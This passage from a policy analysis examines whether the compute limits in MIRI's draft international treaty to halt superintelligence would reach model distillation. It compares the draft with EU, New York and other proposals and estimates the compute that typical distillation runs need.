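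Parrack is more optimistic about acting alone. He thinks the American lead in models is "functionally illusory" as long as China can take it by distilling the models, stealing their weights or copying research secrets. He sees compute as the lasting advantage, so he thinks the United States could give up some of its lead to improve safety and security, then spend enough on research to match or exceed China's pace. A slowdown might not even set the United States back much, because accidents have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. He assumes that export controls hold and that laboratories use the time to make theft harder.

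Lifland thinks the lead is much too short. In his view, making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research now to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government tried to slow China down.

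tilmanr and Schaeffer come closest to the question of a cap. They think people ask the wrong thing when they ask how many months behind Chinese models are, because that lag depends on help that might stop. What matters for a slowdown is how the gap would change if American companies slowed. If distillation supplies much of China's progress and providers can prevent it, an American slowdown would cost less of the lead than today's short lag suggests. That makes better protection of existing models a useful first step for anyone who wants American companies to slow down without waiting for China.

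Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run Global Times say that both American camps want to contain China and preserve American dominance. These experts are on one side of the rivalry, but a plan that slows the leaders while cutting followers off from models and chips would look like containment to Beijing whatever its purpose. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that would keep it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries.

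## Would the limits in a halt agreement reach distillation?

The limits would mostly not reach distillation, even if a halt bound followers as well as the leading companies. The most detailed proposal for such a halt limits how much computing goes into training a model. Distillation takes so little that a follower could do it legally, without approval, on chips that nobody monitors. The same limits would restrict reinforcement learning much more, and followers need reinforcement learning to surpass the models they distill from.

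### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It contains the full text of a treaty that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead it, and an international technical body would run it. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. But it has exact numbers and definitions, so one can work out what it would allow:

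| Limit | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Larger training runs need approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No larger runs on a model that already exists |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No larger training runs at all |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

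An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training is any run that follows a model's pre-training, including all further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues included existing models because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and had released many of them openly. A treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it might stop people from making large changes to them.

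Training an existing model on a teacher's text is therefore post-training under the draft. It escapes the limits only because it is small.

### How much distillation fits under the limits

By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a dense student with 32 billion parameters needs approval after about 52 billion tokens and reaches the ban at about 520 billion. The times below assume 16 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed:

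| Training data | Compute | Status under the draft | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, as in DeepSeek's R1 dataset | 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | No approval needed | 1.4 days |
| 52 billion | 10²² | Approval line | 18 days |
| 100 billion, the rough guess for MiniMax | 1.9 × 10²² | Needs approval | 35 days |
| 400 billion, Lambert's upper estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax | 7.7 × 10²² | Needs approval | 140 days |
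| 520 billion | 10²³ | Ban | 183 days |

Training a model on DeepSeek's dataset would take a thirteenth of the compute at which approval is required. Training on the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected from Claude would stay below the compute level at which training is banned, even using the largest estimate of how much they collected.

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit with much larger runs in mind. They calculate that a 16-chip cluster, using faster, less precise arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would therefore seriously hinder secret pre-training, but not distillation runs that take only a day or two.

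The draft also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Conventional training takes at least 16 bytes per parameter, so the 32B student would fit, needing about 510 gigabytes, but DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need nearly 11,000 gigabytes. A laboratory would therefore struggle to retrain its largest model in secret. But it could train the model openly in a monitored data centre, because the draft allows any run below 10²² FLOP without oversight. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so DeepSeek could train it on up to 45 billion tokens of a teacher's text within that limit.

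R1's own training, which relied on reinforcement learning, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP at 25% utilisation. That would exceed the draft's post-training limit. Distilling R1 into a 32B student took less than a hundredth of that compute. The draft would therefore make it much harder for a follower to develop new abilities than to copy existing ones.

### Splitting a run into smaller ones

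The draft has no rule for adding up the compute of successive runs. A follower with 100 billion tokens could train a model on half of them, save it, and later train it on the other half. Each run would take 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the approval threshold.

An inspector might object that the two halves are a single computational process. The draft also forbids research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade" its thresholds and bars owners from rotating small sets of chips between sites to avoid monitoring. But a laboratory that trained on a new batch of data every month could plausibly call each batch a separate run.

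A clause that counted all post-training of a model towards one total would fix this. It wouldn't stop distillation, though, because a developer could still train the 32B student on 13 datasets the size of DeepSeek's before needing approval, and on 130 before reaching the ban. The clause would also require developers to keep records of small runs that they don't currently have to report.

### The teacher's work is inference

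Most of what makes distillation effective happens before the student starts training, when the teacher model generates the data. Generating data is inference, which means running a finished model. It changes no parameters, so it doesn't count as training under the draft agreement.

Scher and colleagues permit inference because they want people to keep the benefits of existing services such as ChatGPT. One of their monitoring ideas is to connect chips with slow network cables, which would allow inference but prevent large-scale training. Such a data centre could still produce training data for student models, and an inspector would see the same activity as when it answers customers.

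Existing rules have the same gap. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate inference, found that current compute thresholds impose obligations only on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation to stay below a threshold.

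An open-weight teacher can even run on an unmonitored cluster. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a third as many as training, so generating 4 billion tokens with R1 would take 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At one byte each, all its parameters fit in the memory of 16 H100s. Even at 5% of their maximum speed, those chips would generate the tokens in about four days. A follower could generate the data and train the student in under a week, or in under three weeks if it kept only a quarter of the responses.

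The same distinction could weaken the limit on reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are part of the process that updates its parameters, so they probably count as training. But a developer could have its model attempt many tasks, save the best attempts, and fine-tune on them in a separate run. The attempts would then look like inference, and only the fine-tuning would clearly count as training.

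### Counting the teacher's compute

The EU counts training compute more broadly. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP generally counts as general-purpose, and one trained with more than 10²⁵ is presumed to pose systemic risks, so its developer must test it, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't binding, explain how the Commission interprets these thresholds and describe training compute as "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include the compute they spend on generating synthetic data.

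Adopting that rule in the draft would change little. R1's 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the student's 7.7 × 10²⁰ add up to about a ninth of the approval line. If the follower kept only one response in four, the total would be about a fifth. A teacher that used a trillion parameters for each token would bring the total to 8.8 × 10²¹, still just under the line. A follower that buys text from a closed provider can't do this calculation, because the provider doesn't publish the model's size.

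A second, much stricter EU rule counts the compute used to train the original model toward the total for any distilled version (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Under the draft, this rule would ban every model distilled from R1, however small the dataset, because pre-training R1's base model, V3, alone took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

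A ban on distillation would cover academic projects like Alpaca, and perhaps any developer whose web data contained chatbot answers, as xAI and DeepSeek both say theirs did. An exemption for small amounts would protect these developers, but followers could then collect up to the limit from each of several teacher models. Inspectors would also need to trace text that a follower had bought from a data vendor.

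New York tried a limit based on money. Under the RAISE Act as the governor signed it, a developer that spent at least $5 million on distilling a frontier model had produced another frontier model, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). At recent API prices, 100 billion tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $2 million, so even a large campaign could stay below that line. (Amendments have since changed which developers the act covers, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes.)

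### Proposals with higher thresholds

Most other proposals would restrict distillation even less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the proposals' thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two plans from 2025, would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵.

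| Proposal | Ban | Tokens a 32B student could train on |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, post-training | 10²³ FLOP | 520 billion |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 52 trillion |
| *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 5,200 trillion |

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a follower could pre-train a new base model as large as V3 without reaching that level. Distillation datasets are much smaller, so training on one would not come near the higher limits.

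*A Narrow Path* proposes one rule that could work better, which is to require a licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities, regardless of how much compute they use. That would in principle cover a student trained on 4 billion tokens, but to enforce it, somebody would have to find out that the training took place and show that it made the model more capable.

### Approved techniques and restricted research

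Besides limiting compute, Scher and colleagues' draft requires any developer above 10²² FLOP to show inspectors all its code and training data and to use only techniques from an approved list. Inspectors could learn from the data that a model had written the examples. They would learn much less from the code, because fine-tuning on a teacher's text uses the same loss as fine-tuning on text written by people. To exclude distillation, the list would have to restrict the sources of training data as well as the algorithms. The draft leaves the list's contents to the technical body.

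This check would matter most for new base models. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of six at most. With enough data from a teacher, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one that would otherwise take 6 × 10²⁴, nearly twice as much as V3's pre-training. Inspectors could refuse to approve the 10²⁴ run, but they couldn't block runs below 10²² FLOP, which don't have to follow the list.

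The draft also defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include data curation and data generation. But the term doesn't appear in any of its rules, so the definition doesn't restrict anything. Negotiators could fix this by adding the term to the approved list or to the limits on research.

Those limits apply to work that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models or sharply reduce the compute they need. They could cover new distillation methods, and perhaps experiments to find the best mix of teacher data. But a follower isn't doing research when it applies a published recipe, such as the one DeepSeek published in 2025.

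The technical body may test models to decide whether to tighten the thresholds. Its director can lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs American and Chinese consent. However, the tests apply only to models from declared runs, and a small distillation run does not have to be declared.

### What it would cost to close the gap

The draft could delay superintelligence even if it fails to stop distillation, because copying a frozen teacher doesn't by itself take a student beyond that teacher. The gap is more serious if the halt is meant to keep existing models' dangerous skills from spreading to many more developers.

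The simplest fix is to lower the limits. The approval threshold would have to be below 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to cover training a 32B student on 4 billion tokens, and lower still for smaller students. Many university projects would then need permission from two governments. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters to 8 H100s, but the training run would still take less than three days on a cluster of that size.

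Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from their cooling equipment. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. A 16-chip cluster is even smaller, so inspectors would depend on sales records and informants. Even the existing draft allows two years to find all clusters of between 16 and 100 chips.

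Another approach is to control who can buy large amounts of a model's text. The draft has no such rule for its members, although Scher and colleagues suggest that countries outside the agreement could lose API access. A treaty could require the same protection for every closed model, including Chinese ones, which no single provider can do. Followers could then no longer turn to whichever company guarded its model least.

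Resellers could still spread their requests over thousands of ordinary-looking accounts, and strict usage caps or identity checks would burden honest customers. None of these measures would affect distillation from open-weight models.

A limit based on capability tests would apply however a developer made its model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would instead use tests to lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of capability with less compute than before.

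Distillation would make that adjustment misleading. A 32B student that came close to R1 with 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP would suggest that the post-training limit was more than a hundred times too high. But the student needed so little compute only because R1 already existed, and a developer without a teacher would need far more. A limit low enough to constrain a developer with a teacher would be much too strict for one without. Testing finished models directly would be fairer, provided that inspectors knew the models existed.

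### Why released weights stay available

Even if inspectors found a dangerous student model, they couldn't be sure of deleting every copy. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, and that a state has no reliable way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted them all. If the developer has already published the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, thousands of people may have copies that can't be recalled.

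Barnett describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. He lists 15 ways this could happen, from smuggled chips to public dependence on AI. He rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, or one that further training could make catastrophically dangerous, as almost impossible to reverse. He also says that training thresholds depend on two conditions: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. Distillation isn't on his list, but it threatens both conditions because a good enough teacher model lets a developer with a small cluster produce a much more capable model than it could alone.

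If a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They could look for forbidden uses or allow chips to run only approved models, but either approach would require monitoring even small clusters. Barnett considers this so much harder than restricting training that he recommends acting before anyone trains such a model.

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft when running existing models seemed fairly safe. In August 2025, they saw no clear sign that those models could do much to help create superintelligence. A year later, OpenAI was worried about the cybersecurity risk from Astra. A halt that began now would leave more capable models running than the draft assumed, and followers could distill any they had access to into smaller models.
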